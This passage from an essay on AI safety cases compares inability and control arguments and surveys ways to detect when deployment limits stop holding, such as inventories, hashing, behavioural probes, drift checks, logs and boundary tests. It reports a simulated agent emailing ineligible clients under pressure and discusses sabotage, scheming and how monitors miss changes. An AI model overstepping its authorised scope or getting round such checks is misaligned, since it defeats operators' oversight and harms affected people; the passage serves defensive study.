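Continuous learning would also make successful test results less durable. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network can overwrite what it knew when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model might lose a skill it had demonstrated in a test, or lose its training to refuse harmful requests. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from its tested state and requiring a new evaluation when it passes that limit. Nobody has yet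 established a measure of that distance that reliably tracks dangerous abilities.

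## Should a safety argument rest on what a model cannot do or on what it is not permitted to do?

A model can cause a harm only if it has both the ability and the opportunity, so a safety case only has to show that one is missing. "Not permitted" here means the configuration gives the model no way to cause the harm.

For the most capable current models, neither what a model cannot do nor what it is not permitted to do looks like a strong enough basis for a safety argument alone. A better argument relies on a few limits that are hard to change, supported by tests of what the model could do if those limits failed.

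*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two grounds with a robber and a diamond. In an "inability" argument, the robber is an infant who couldn't steal the diamond wherever it was, while in a "control" argument, the robber has the skill but is in jail and can't get to it. Control covers monitoring as well as restrictions.

An inability argument also has to identify the right ability. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation, and its tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found no proof that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security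 company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither event required any stealth, only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks, so a system with enough access may need very little ability to do severe harm.

### How the two grounds compare

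| | The model lacks the ability | The deployment gives no opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| How the claim usually fails | Better elicitation shows that it was wrong at birth | Somebody changes a tool, account or network |
| Cost of a re-check | A new round of tests | Seconds for one limit, months for a whole company |
| Who can change the facts | The developer, and anyone who can fine-tune the model | The operator, users, tool publishers and suppliers |
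| Can anyone enforce it? | Only indirectly, through training | Yes |
| Does it survive theft or open release of the weights? | Yes, if it also covers modified copies | No |

The clearest advantage of arguing from what a model cannot do is that the argument still holds if the model is stolen. A thief chooses which tools to connect to a stolen model, so claims about the original deployment no longer help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two example claims. In one, the system is restricted but capable of serious harm, so the developer must also show that nobody will modify it to use those capabilities or steal its weights. In the other, the system is incapable of serious harm, so it is safe however anyone modifies or uses it.

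However, a claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to support if it must hold even after the weights are stolen, because it has to cover whatever the thief might do to the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for better scaffolds and withdraw a model that became dangerous, but an inability argument that relies on withdrawal holds only if nobody else has a copy of the weights.

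Re-checking an ability is slow because testers need to keep up with new elicitation methods. Outside review also takes time, and Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single round of comments. They judged DeepMind's tests only weak evidence that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real deployment, partly because DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and scaffolds. DeepMind also did not say how long its safety case would remain valid, although developers actively work to improve some of these abilities because they make products more useful.

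### Are affordance claims too short-lived to bear weight?

The argument against relying on affordance claims is that too many people can make them false. About one server record in eight in the official MCP registry changed within 30 days. Few such changes open a path to serious harm, but tools are only one part of a deployment. Affordance claims may also stop being true before the safety case is finished. Anthropic (2025) mostly used evidence from before 20 August for its pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work, and finished the report 67 days later, on 26 October. At the invented rate used earlier, one path-opening change every 200 days, a claim that was true on 20 August would have a 72% chance of still being true on 26 October.

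Those who favor relying on permissions can reply that it matters little if a claim soon goes out of date, as long as it is easy to check again. A program inside the deployment can try to open a forbidden connection every hour, and if it succeeds, the operator can block that connection. Nobody can block a skill in the same way. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to train a skill away, but they have to check the result with capability tests, which can't prove that a skill is gone.

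Engineers in older industries would probably favour limits that are part of the design. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on the fact that a developer found no problems at deployment. But they also want assurance to continue until a system is retired, so a network limit checked only once, at launch, would not satisfy them.

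The reply is convincing for a single limit, such as one machine's network access, but less so for an agent that works across a whole company. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says that Anthropic's pilot report took about six months. Most of the recent work went into finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. Bowman expects later reports to be faster, but a company can't repeat that work every hour.

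### Hard limits and settings

Some affordance claims last much longer than others. Suppose the retailer gives its support assistant no payment credential, and the retailer's bank accepts payments only from a separate system. Somebody would have to issue a credential and change the arrangement with the bank before the assistant could move money. If the retailer connects a payment tool but leaves it switched off in a menu, one click would let the assistant move money. The claim "the assistant cannot move money" is true of both setups when checked, but only in the first could it reasonably support a safety case for long.

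Neither the users nor the AI system can remove a hard limit by changing a setting. The standard example is a missing network connection. The difference between a hard limit and a setting is partly one of degree, since a firewall rule may be a hard limit for the assistant and its users but a setting for the network administrator. A safety case should therefore specify who can remove each limit and whether that person needs anyone else's agreement.

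A safety argument based on what a model cannot do also depends on whether the limit exists. Anthropic's cyber evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, which would have been a hard limit, but they did have access. Testers can't rely on a missing connection until they have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment and failed.

Hard limits make a system less useful, so developers can't apply them everywhere. Denying a coding agent access to the company's code would make it safe, but it couldn't do its job. The power to change permissions is one of the better places for a hard limit. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview works extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company but does not have permission to manage access controls. If that holds, the model can't simply grant itself new tools, so the capabilities it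 could reach stay closer to the ones it has now.

### Are the two grounds independent?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is able to cause some harm, and a 40% chance that the claim "no path leads to this harm" has failed. If the two are independent, the chance that the model has both the ability and the opportunity is

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

If the claim fails 80% of the time when the model is able, the chance doubles:

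0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The overall failure rate can still be 40% in the second case, because the claim would fail only about 36% of the time when the model isn't able. The worst possible figure is 0.1, which would mean that the claim always failed when the model was able and so added no protection. All of these figures are chances that the means for harm exist. For harm to occur, the model or a user would also have to use those means.

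The difference can be much larger with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts with a safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Five such safeguards would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but the chance could be close to 1% if one cause could defeat all five.

There are good reasons to expect ability and opportunity to go together. The simplest is that tools make a model more capable. If somebody connects a tool for running code, a model may gain both access to other computers and a way to test its attacks until one works.

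A more capable model may also obtain affordances that nobody meant to give it, by finding a flaw, finding a stray password, or persuading an employee to help. Anthropic's April update says Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions.

Organisations also tend to give more capable models more access. Anthropic said in its pilot report that Opus 4's unreliability greatly affected how widely the company used it and with what affordances. By April 2026, Anthropic was using the more capable Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. The improvement that weakened the inability claim therefore probably also widened the model's access.

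This dependence can reduce the value of frequent checks. Suppose that better monitoring cuts the overall chance of a failed affordance claim from 40% to 10%. Under independence, the chance that the model is able and the claim also fails drops from 4% to 1%. But if monitoring mainly catches harmless mistakes, and the claim still fails 80% of the time when the model is able, that chance stays at 8%. The developer therefore needs to know how often the claim fails when the model is able, which the average failure rate doesn't show.

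Testers can give the model the tools that the deployment is supposed to withhold and see whether it can then cause the harm. If it still can't after serious elicitation, an out-of-date claim about its permissions is less worrying. Testers can also put their most capable model inside the restricted deployment and ask it to get out.

### Deployment practice in a simulated small firm

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) argues that how a small firm deploys an agent matters more than which model it chooses. The study simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contact records. An agent, running on deepseek-chat in the main experiments, had to email quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing. A simulated manager then complained up to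 six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to include anyone ineligible.

In some runs the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, and in others they said only that it helped with client communications and reporting. Voroshilov then tried four controls on the agent with the vague instructions:

- a statement of the authorised task, repeated at every turn
- a restriction on what the contact search could return
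- a log of what the agent did
- a check before each email went out

| Set-up | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated in the instructions | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions left out, all four controls added | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The same, without the search restriction | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
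| The same, with only the log and the final check | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's abstract compares 13 breaches with 2, but the 2 comes from a milder version with three complaints instead of six. With six complaints in both conditions, the counts were 13 and 4. A difference that large would still arise by chance in only about one in 400 such experiments.

The stated conditions were instructions, so they changed only what the agent was allowed to do. The search restriction and the final check changed what it could do. With only the log and the check in place, the agent tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. This is good evidence that an enforced limit can work even when the model's judgement fails, at least if the model isn't trying to defeat the limit. The drawback was that in two of those runs the agent emailed no one.

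The study is much weaker evidence about the choice of model. Voroshilov ran a second model, GPT-4o, only twice, both times with the conditions left out, and both runs hit a 40-step limit before they finished. One had already reached 28 ineligible people. Because no second model was tested with the conditions included, the study shows that deployment practice mattered a great deal for one model, but not that it matters more than the choice of model.

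The firm's data also affected which rule the agent broke. With the main set of records, the agent ignored investor status but respected consent. With another set, ignoring investor status would have added few contacts, and the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs. A firm that tested this agent on one set of records might therefore have wrongly predicted which rules it would follow on another.

The study has other limitations. It covers one imaginary firm and one task, and Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages and scored the results alone. Voroshilov also works commercially in AI governance and developed the controls. The paper says that each control is sufficient by itself, but none of the reported set-ups used the search restriction alone, and the log was never meant to change the agent's behaviour.

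### Declaring the assumptions

Both grounds depend on assumptions that a safety case may leave unstated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three that have to hold before tests of an existing model can show that it lacks dangerous abilities:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the safe practice task would also fail the dangerous one.
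- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is people misusing a model. They see no clear way at present to justify the second and third when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might use methods that no human would think of. They list seven more assumptions for predicting what future models will be able to do, and consider several of them impossible to justify at present. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability emerges for testers to catch them.

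They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, that outside experts review both, and that development stop if the reasons are inadequate. They argue that without good reasons, the results support no conclusion beyond the specific tests. Applied strictly, this standard might already have halted most frontier development, since they say nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions.

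Their discussion of misuse gives another reason to doubt that the two grounds are independent. If testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access, they can be more confident that they have matched what malicious users could achieve. The claim that users can't get dangerous help then depends partly on what the deployment lets them do. If somebody steals the weights, users may have as much access as the testers, and the test results no longer have that margin of safety.

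The proposal is about capability tests, but it would suit affordance claims just as well. For the retailer's assistant, the list might include "no user can connect a payment account" and "the model's supplier has not switched on web browsing". An inspector could check both in an afternoon, whereas confirming that testers have found everything a model can do would take longer and may be impossible.

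### What developers have argued in practice

In 2024, UK AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments based on capability tests were therefore enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on what a model cannot do, but that this would probably not remain the main argument in the long run.

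Anthropic had hoped to base its 2025 pilot report on three largely independent arguments: the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, it did not intend to, and staff would stop it if it tried. Bowman says this didn't quite work. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Nobody could rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no leading laboratory had all the infrastructure for a really compelling argument that staff would stop sabotage.

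The report instead examined nine routes to catastrophe and argued against each with a different mix of evidence. Limits on Opus 4's ability gave strong reassurance about long, secretive plans but less about single harmful actions. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability to commit sabotage. The report also relied on the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and security measures that limited the actions available to it. It warned that a substantial weakening of any one of these could substantially raise the risk.

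Bowman also mentions a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to be crucial to two or three of the nine routes. The safety of those routes had depended on an affordance claim that nobody had yet written down.

Inability has since taken on a narrower role in safety arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment. A model could be quite capable of causing harm and still be unable to fool such an assessment, in which case the results can support an argument about how it will behave.

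The April update on Mythos Preview says that, for use inside Anthropic, the company can't rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of the routes to harm, because the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved. The update leaves out the risks from use outside Anthropic because the company had not released the model generally. The argument about outside use therefore depended almost entirely on limited release. But limited release is also an affordance claim that can fail, as it did when contractors obtained an API key, although there were probably too few of them to matter for the routes Anthropic had in mind.

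Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a revised version of DeepMind's argument that relies less on a model's inability and more on safeguards. It finds that many objections that would be fatal to an argument from inability alone matter less when the argument relies largely on safeguards, and it says there is good reason to drop the inability branch. One of these objections is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a system stealth that the tested model lacked. But the revised argument needs its safeguards to be sufficient together, which requires that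 no single failure can defeat them all. The paper lists the possibility of such a failure as an open objection and rates it "high", the same rating it gives to the objection about tools and memory.

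## What monitoring would show that a claim has expired?

A safety case can rely on a limit on a deployment's permissions only while that limit holds, so the operator needs a way to notice when it stops holding. The operator can compare successive lists of what it has connected, store fingerprints of what it reviewed, send test calls to its tools, compare running infrastructure with a written specification, read logs, or try to exceed the limit in a harmless way. Each method detects some changes that the others miss.

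### A versioned inventory

The simplest method is to keep a structured file listing a deployment's tools, permissions, memory, credentials and approval steps. The operator saves a copy with each release. Before the next release, a program compares the new file with the old one and lists the differences, and a reviewer checks whether any of them makes a claim false.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format for such a file. "BOM" stands for bill of materials, a list that many software companies already keep of the code libraries in their products. A list of libraries might show that an agent includes a browser, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. AgentRiskBOM therefore has fields for each tool's side effects, the scope of each credential, how long memory lasts, which actions need a person's approval and what the operator logs.

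Dutta and Moharir wrote these files for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and then made up to three random changes to each file. Some changes added a tool or widened a permission, and others switched off logging or removed an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and categorized each correctly.

This result is limited because the researchers made the changes directly in the files, and a program that compares two structured files should find every difference between them. The test doesn't measure how often a file matches the deployment it describes. In the retailer's case, the comparison would reveal a payment tool that somebody added through the proper process, but it would miss an employee's newly linked mailbox, or a new input that a publisher added to an existing tool, unless somebody updated the file.

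An operator can reduce this problem by having a program fill in part of the file, for example by querying each server for its current list of tools. People will still have to fill in some entries themselves, such as who has to approve a refund.

AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score, which an operator might use to decide which changes to review. When Dutta and Moharir compared this score with one from a second formula, the two ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but assigned the same risk label only 46% of the time. The score can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but skipping a change because the agent's risk label stayed the same would be risky.

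### Content-binding and sweeps

An inventory entry such as "parcel lookup, approved in March" doesn't show whether the tool is still the one that somebody approved. Content-binding ties an approval to the exact text that the reviewer read:

1. A reviewer reads the tool's definition and approves it.
2. A program computes a hash of the definition and stores it with the approval. A hash is a short string that will almost certainly come out differently if even one character of the text changes.
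3. Before anyone relies on the approval, the program fetches the current definition and hashes it again.
4. If the two hashes differ, the program marks the approval as out of date until somebody reviews the new text.

A sweep re-checks everything on a fixed schedule, including new tools that have no stored hash yet and tools whose text nobody has fetched since the last review.

Bharti estimated how many reviews content-binding and scheduled sweeps would each require for the descriptions in the official MCP registry, which had about 19,000 servers at the end of the study. Content-binding would require about 39 new reviews a day, since about that many descriptions changed daily in the study's last month. Sweeping the whole registry would take about 2,700 reviews a day on a weekly schedule, or about 630 on a monthly one. A single company has far fewer tools, so it could probably do both.

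A small group of servers produces most of the changes, but in Bharti's test, re-checking only the servers that had changed most often would have missed most of those that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by how often their descriptions had changed during a training period and took the top 5%. This group included only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed later, or about 10% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are also counted.

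Ranking servers by their earlier description changes did help predict later ones. In a separate comparison, 13.8% of servers with an earlier change had another in the following month, while 2.8% of the rest had one. But only 613 of the 12,193 servers had a change in the 44-day training period, just enough to fill the top 5% (609 servers). Anyone who wanted to check more servers than that would have had to choose the rest without any earlier changes to rank them by.

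Bharti also runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and checked 18,543 of its verdicts against the current registry. Of these, 747 (4%) were about text the registry no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so a time limit alone would have missed the other 734.

About half of the outdated verdicts, 379, were already outdated when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry and judged text that the publisher had since replaced. The other 368 became outdated when a publisher changed the text afterwards. Comparing hashes of the text the scanner had judged and the text now in the registry revealed both kinds. Bharti has since set the scanner to refuse any copy of the registry more than 24 hours old. These counts come from one scanner, so others may have a different mix, and Bharti has not released the underlying records.

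Hashing can also produce false alarms. Bharti first counted 781 verdicts as out of date, but 34 of them were still current. The scanner had trimmed blank space from the text before hashing it, and the later comparison had not.

A hash detects changes only in the text that was hashed. If the operator hashes only the registry's description of a tool, a change to the tool's inputs can go unnoticed. Even if the operator hashes the full definition, the program behind it can still change without changing the hash. A matching hash also doesn't show that the reviewer judged the text correctly in the first place.

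### Behavioural probes

To detect a change in the program behind an unchanged definition, an operator can call the tool and look at what comes back. A behavioural probe is a test call whose response the operator compares with a trusted earlier response. *ProbeID*, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. When the operator first approves a tool, a program generates test inputs from the tool's schema, such as the largest and smallest permitted values. It sends them to the tool and stores the responses.
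2. The program removes details that change from call to call, such as timestamps.
3. Later, it secretly picks some of the stored inputs at random and sends them again.
4. It scores how far each new response is from the stored one, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), and averages the scores.
5. If several tools claim to be the approved one, the program picks the tool with the lowest average. It declines to choose if even the lowest average is too high, or if the two lowest are too close together.

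Chen and colleagues prove how many probes are enough to pick the right tool when impostors have copied its description:

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ).

Here m is the number of probes, n is the number of tools in the registry, k is the number of impostors added to it, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong tool. The margin γ is the average distance between the closest wrong tool's responses and the stored ones, minus the same average for the right tool. ln is the natural logarithm.

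The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one tool, the chance that the average of m scores is at least ε away from its true value is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For n + k tools, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most n + k times that bound. If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the right tool must have the lowest average. Setting ε = γ/2 and requiring the total chance to be less than δ gives the formula.

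With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and a 5% chance of error, the number of probes m must exceed 8 × ln(360) ≈ 47.1, so 48 are enough. Doubling the number of candidates adds only five or six probes. Halving the margin raises the number to 189, because m grows with the inverse square of the margin. Each probe goes to every candidate, so 48 probes for nine candidates require up to 432 calls.

An operator monitoring its own deployment usually has only one tool under each name and wants to know whether that tool has changed. In this case, the program accepts the tool if its average score is below a threshold and refuses it otherwise. The formula still applies with n + k = 1, and a margin of 0.5 requires 30 probes.

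The guarantee holds only if the stored responses come from a trustworthy tool and the probes are independent of one another. The probes are not independent if the tool retains information from earlier calls, but the operator can reduce this problem by starting a fresh copy of the tool for each round of tests.

Chen and colleagues tried the method with an AI agent on 16 tasks that used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the tools' servers with fake servers that had identical descriptions but returned some wrong values. They called a task tainted if the agent received at least one value that the genuine server would not have returned.

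| | No probes | Up to 512 probes per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 | 20 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The method never refused a genuine tool in this study. The benchmark's measure of task success was perfect in every condition, including the one with 93 wrong values, so an operator watching only that measure would have seen nothing unusual.

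All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools whose changes no probe exposed, so sending the same probes more often would not have helped. One tool calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The probes used names of matrices that didn't exist, so the original tool and the altered version returned the same error. The other converts batches of units. The program could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that had been altered.

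The full check takes about 500 calls each time the program judges a tool. A smaller version used 32 probes and checked only whether each response was exactly the same as before. In one run it left 22 wrong values and eight tainted tasks, which is about as good a result with a fifteenth of the calls. The smaller version suits tools that always give the same answer to the same question, but works less well for tools whose answers vary.

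The lightweight version did less well on real changes. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the seven published tools that had changed in their eleven-week study, it refused only three. Three of the other four had a single stored probe, too few for the threshold ever to trigger a refusal, and the fourth gave answers that varied too much from the start.

Even perfectly matching responses can hide changes that matter for affordance claims. A parcel tool could return the correct delivery date while also copying the customer's address to a third party. It could also gain an optional input for a destination address and still answer every old probe as before. A hash of the tool's definition would reveal the new input, so probes and hashes work better together. Because probes actually run the tool, an operator should send them only to read-only tools or to a sandboxed copy.

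### Comparing infrastructure with its specification

Many of the most important limits, such as network rules and account permissions, are set in the cloud infrastructure around the tools. Terraform, the most widely used program for managing infrastructure from a written file, has a command that reads the live settings and lists where they differ from the file.

In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) made 62 changes to a test environment with 847 cloud resources, and Terraform's plain comparison flagged all of them. Only eight affected security, and 34 were routine adjustments to the number of running machines. An administrator who sees a list like this every day may stop reading it.

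Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, therefore sorts changes by severity. Showing only the two highest levels reduced the 62 alerts to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The tool had classed the eighth, a change to the software that runs a cloud function, as medium. Because the test included only eight security changes, the share that such a filter would keep in general could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. An operator who relies on a specific claim could instead list the settings it depends on and request an alert for any change to them, whatever the change's severity.

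The comparison also has to run successfully to show that a claim has expired. In Bhagvanthakur's environment, scans initially failed for 80% of the workspaces (separately managed groups of resources) because files were missing, and about 15% still failed after a fix. An operator should treat a claim as unchecked when its scan fails, since a report with no differences could otherwise mean either that nothing changed or that the scan didn't run.

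A larger gap is that Terraform checks only the resources it manages. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, point out that Terraform misses a resource somebody creates by hand, such as a new subnet (a section of a network). Cloud providers' audit logs do record these changes, whichever interface people use. But the logs also contain a lot of noise, including records of resources that somebody created and then deleted, and entries that are out of order.

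Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses language models to work out from these logs what somebody changed and then update the file to match. In tests with 372 scenarios, it produced a correct update 80% of the time on the first attempt and 95% within three. This helps administrators, but it could hide the fact that a safety claim is no longer true. Suppose an engineer opens a network route by hand and NSync adds the route to the file. The file and the deployment now match, so there is no drift left to detect, but the claim that the assistant has no route out is still false. Somebody needs to review such a change before it goes into the file.

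The programs that read the live settings can be wrong too. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, and made one of the agents' monitoring tools return an empty result without an error message. An agent can't easily distinguish this from a healthy system with nothing to report. Their system, RIVA, checks a setting in two different ways before reaching a conclusion about it, such as asking a monitoring tool for a log and then opening the log file directly. With a faulty tool present, RIVA completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary agent. Checking in two ways is sensible, but a system that fails half its tasks is not yet good enough to confirm a safety claim by itself.

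### Logs of tool calls and network traffic

Logs record what a deployment did, while the methods so far examine what it could do. If the retailer's log contains a successful call to a payment service, the claim that the assistant cannot move money is false, whatever the inventory and the specification contain.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists what such a log typically records: every model call, every tool call, every memory read or write, and what led to each action. The memory entries are worth keeping because the other methods barely cover what a memory store contains. When several agents work together, each may keep its own log. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, following one request requires joining the logs of all the agents that handled it.

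An agent's own log may also be incomplete. If a tool starts another program, the log may show only that the agent called the tool. *AgentSight* (2025) instead records from the operating system, capturing both the agent's messages to the model and the actions that follow on the computer. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight can lose track when an action happens later or in an unrelated process, for example when an agent writes a script that another program runs overnight. AgentLoupe labels the files and network connections that each model response leads to, so an investigator can trace the overnight action back to the response behind it. The paper reports that this adds less than 8% to the computer's workload on average.

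The operator can check a claim by comparing the log with the inventory. A call to an unlisted tool or a connection to an unlisted address means the log, the inventory, or both are wrong. A program can make this comparison continuously.

It is harder to detect a worrying pattern of permitted actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, note that permission systems usually judge each action separately. A transfer of $4,800 may look normal, while five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. They propose comparing an agent's recent tool calls with a reference pattern, using a measure called KL divergence:

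D = Σ p × ln(p/q),

where p is a tool's share of recent calls, q is its share in the reference pattern, and Σ means adding up the results for all tools. Suppose the retailer's assistant normally makes 90% of its calls to the help pages and 10% to order records, and this week the shares are 60% and 40%. Then

D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

If the pattern had stayed the same, D would be 0. The operator would set an alarm level by calculating how large D tends to get by chance. A supplier's late delivery could also raise D by prompting customers to ask about their orders, so an alarm would only be a reason to check the configuration. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system on real data.

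The main weakness of logs is that they record only the paths an agent has used, while an affordance claim is about all the paths open to it. An open route to the internet won't appear in the logs until something uses it. Log reviews also miss whatever the reviewer leaves out, as when Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its July 2026 search. And many agents may lack adequate logs. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 agents on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and even the best group, coding agents, averaged only 35 out of 100.

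### Harmless tests of a boundary

The most direct way to check the claim "the assistant cannot do X" is to attempt a harmless version of X:

1. The operator chooses an action that should fail, such as opening a web page that the operator itself controls.
2. A program attempts the action from inside the deployment, with the same account and network connection that the assistant uses.
3. The program also attempts a similar action that should succeed, to confirm that the test itself is working.
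4. If the forbidden action succeeds, the claim is false.

The third step matters because the request can fail even when the assistant has full internet access, for example if the operator's test page is offline. The operator can detect this by requesting the same page from a machine that has internet access.

Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a tool that should release a protected document only to callers with a valid access token. They replaced it with a version that accepted any token. When they sent both valid and invalid tokens, the two versions gave the same answers to the valid ones and different answers to every invalid one, so the replacement was easy to identify. They note that a more careful attacker could have built a tool that rejected the invalid test tokens but accepted one secret token, which the test would not have detected.

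Averaging helps ProbeID recognise a tool, but it is the wrong way to check a boundary, because one forbidden action that succeeds refutes the claim even if 99 others failed. Chen and colleagues' 32-probe check accepted the file server that had begun to list a second directory, because it had only one stored probe for that tool. An operator whose claim depends on which directories an assistant can open should treat any new entry in that list as an alarm.

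A boundary test can find a claim that was wrong from the start as easily as one that has expired, because it doesn't rely on any earlier record. A single request from Anthropic's misconfigured test environments to an outside page would have shown that they were online. But the test covers only the route, account and moment the operator chose. If the retailer tests the payment service directly, it won't discover that the assistant can redirect an expensive order to a new address.

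### How often to check

Content-binding can run just before each use of a tool, so it can detect a change with almost no delay. Sweeps, comparisons with a specification and boundary tests run on a schedule, and the operator has to decide how often.

As in the earlier model of shelf life, if changes arrive at a constant average rate of λ per day, the probability that a record is still correct s days after a check is e^(−λs). If a check every C days brings the record up to date, averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the record is correct:

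(1/C) × ∫₀^C e^(−λs) ds = (1 − e^(−λC))/(λC).

The record is therefore out of date for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λC))/(λC).

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same result for search engines, which keep copies of web pages and must decide how often to refetch them. When λC is small, the share is roughly λC/2, because a change happens, on average, halfway between two checks.

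In the MCP registry, 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days. If the rate is constant, that is about 0.0042 changes per server per day (−ln(0.881)/30). For ten tools from ten different servers, the combined rate is about 0.042 per day. The table's last column uses the earlier invented rate, at which a change opens a path to harm once every 200 days, and assumes the operator closes the path at the next check.

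| Interval between checks | Record out of date | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43% of the time | 7% of the time |
| 7 days | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 2% | 0.2% |

An operator who wants the record to be out of date no more than 5% of the time would need to check about every two and a half days. Regular timing also helps. Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for checks at random times is λC/(1 + λC), where C is now the average interval. An operator who checked whenever somebody remembered, averaging once a week, would have an outdated record 23% of the time, compared with 13% for regular weekly checks.

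A constant rate is only a first approximation. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption by visiting about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted a constant rate well. But different pages had very different rates, and so do MCP servers. With weekly checks, and using Bharti's figures for older servers, the record for ten servers would be out of date about 5% of the time if they had all been stable for two months, and about 34% of the time if they had all changed recently. The rate for a single server isn't constant either, because servers change most often in their first weeks.

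The figures for short intervals are probably too low for a random selection of servers. The rate of 0.0042 per day leaves out repeat changes, each of which makes a freshly checked record outdated again. The registry's daily rate of 1.465% includes them and is about 3.5 times as high. At that rate, the record for ten servers would be out of date about 7% of the time under daily checks, instead of 2%. An operator would get a better estimate by measuring how often its own tools change.

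Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking everything equally often keeps more records current on average than checking items, such as tools, in proportion to how often they change. In their example, one item changes nine times a day, another changes once, and there is time for only one check a day. Checking the slower item keeps its record current for an extra quarter of a day on average. Checking the faster item adds only 1/36 of a day, because it soon changes again.

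This result treats every item as equally important, which is reasonable for web pages but not for an assistant's tools. An outdated record of a payment tool matters more than one of a weather tool. The operator should therefore check most often the limits that its claims depend on, and consider removing any tool that changes too quickly for anyone to review.

The number of calls a check needs also affects how often to run it. For an assistant with 80 tools, a full round of ProbeID would take about 41,000 calls at 512 probes per tool, or about 2,600 at 32. A boundary test may need only two calls, so an operator could run it every hour and run ProbeID weekly.

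| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Can it reveal a claim that was wrong at birth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned inventory | Changes that somebody recorded | Changes that nobody recorded | Rarely, because it compares one record with another |
| Content-binding and sweeps | Any change to the reviewed text, and new tools at the next sweep | Changes to the program behind the text | Yes, if the reviewer read an outdated copy |
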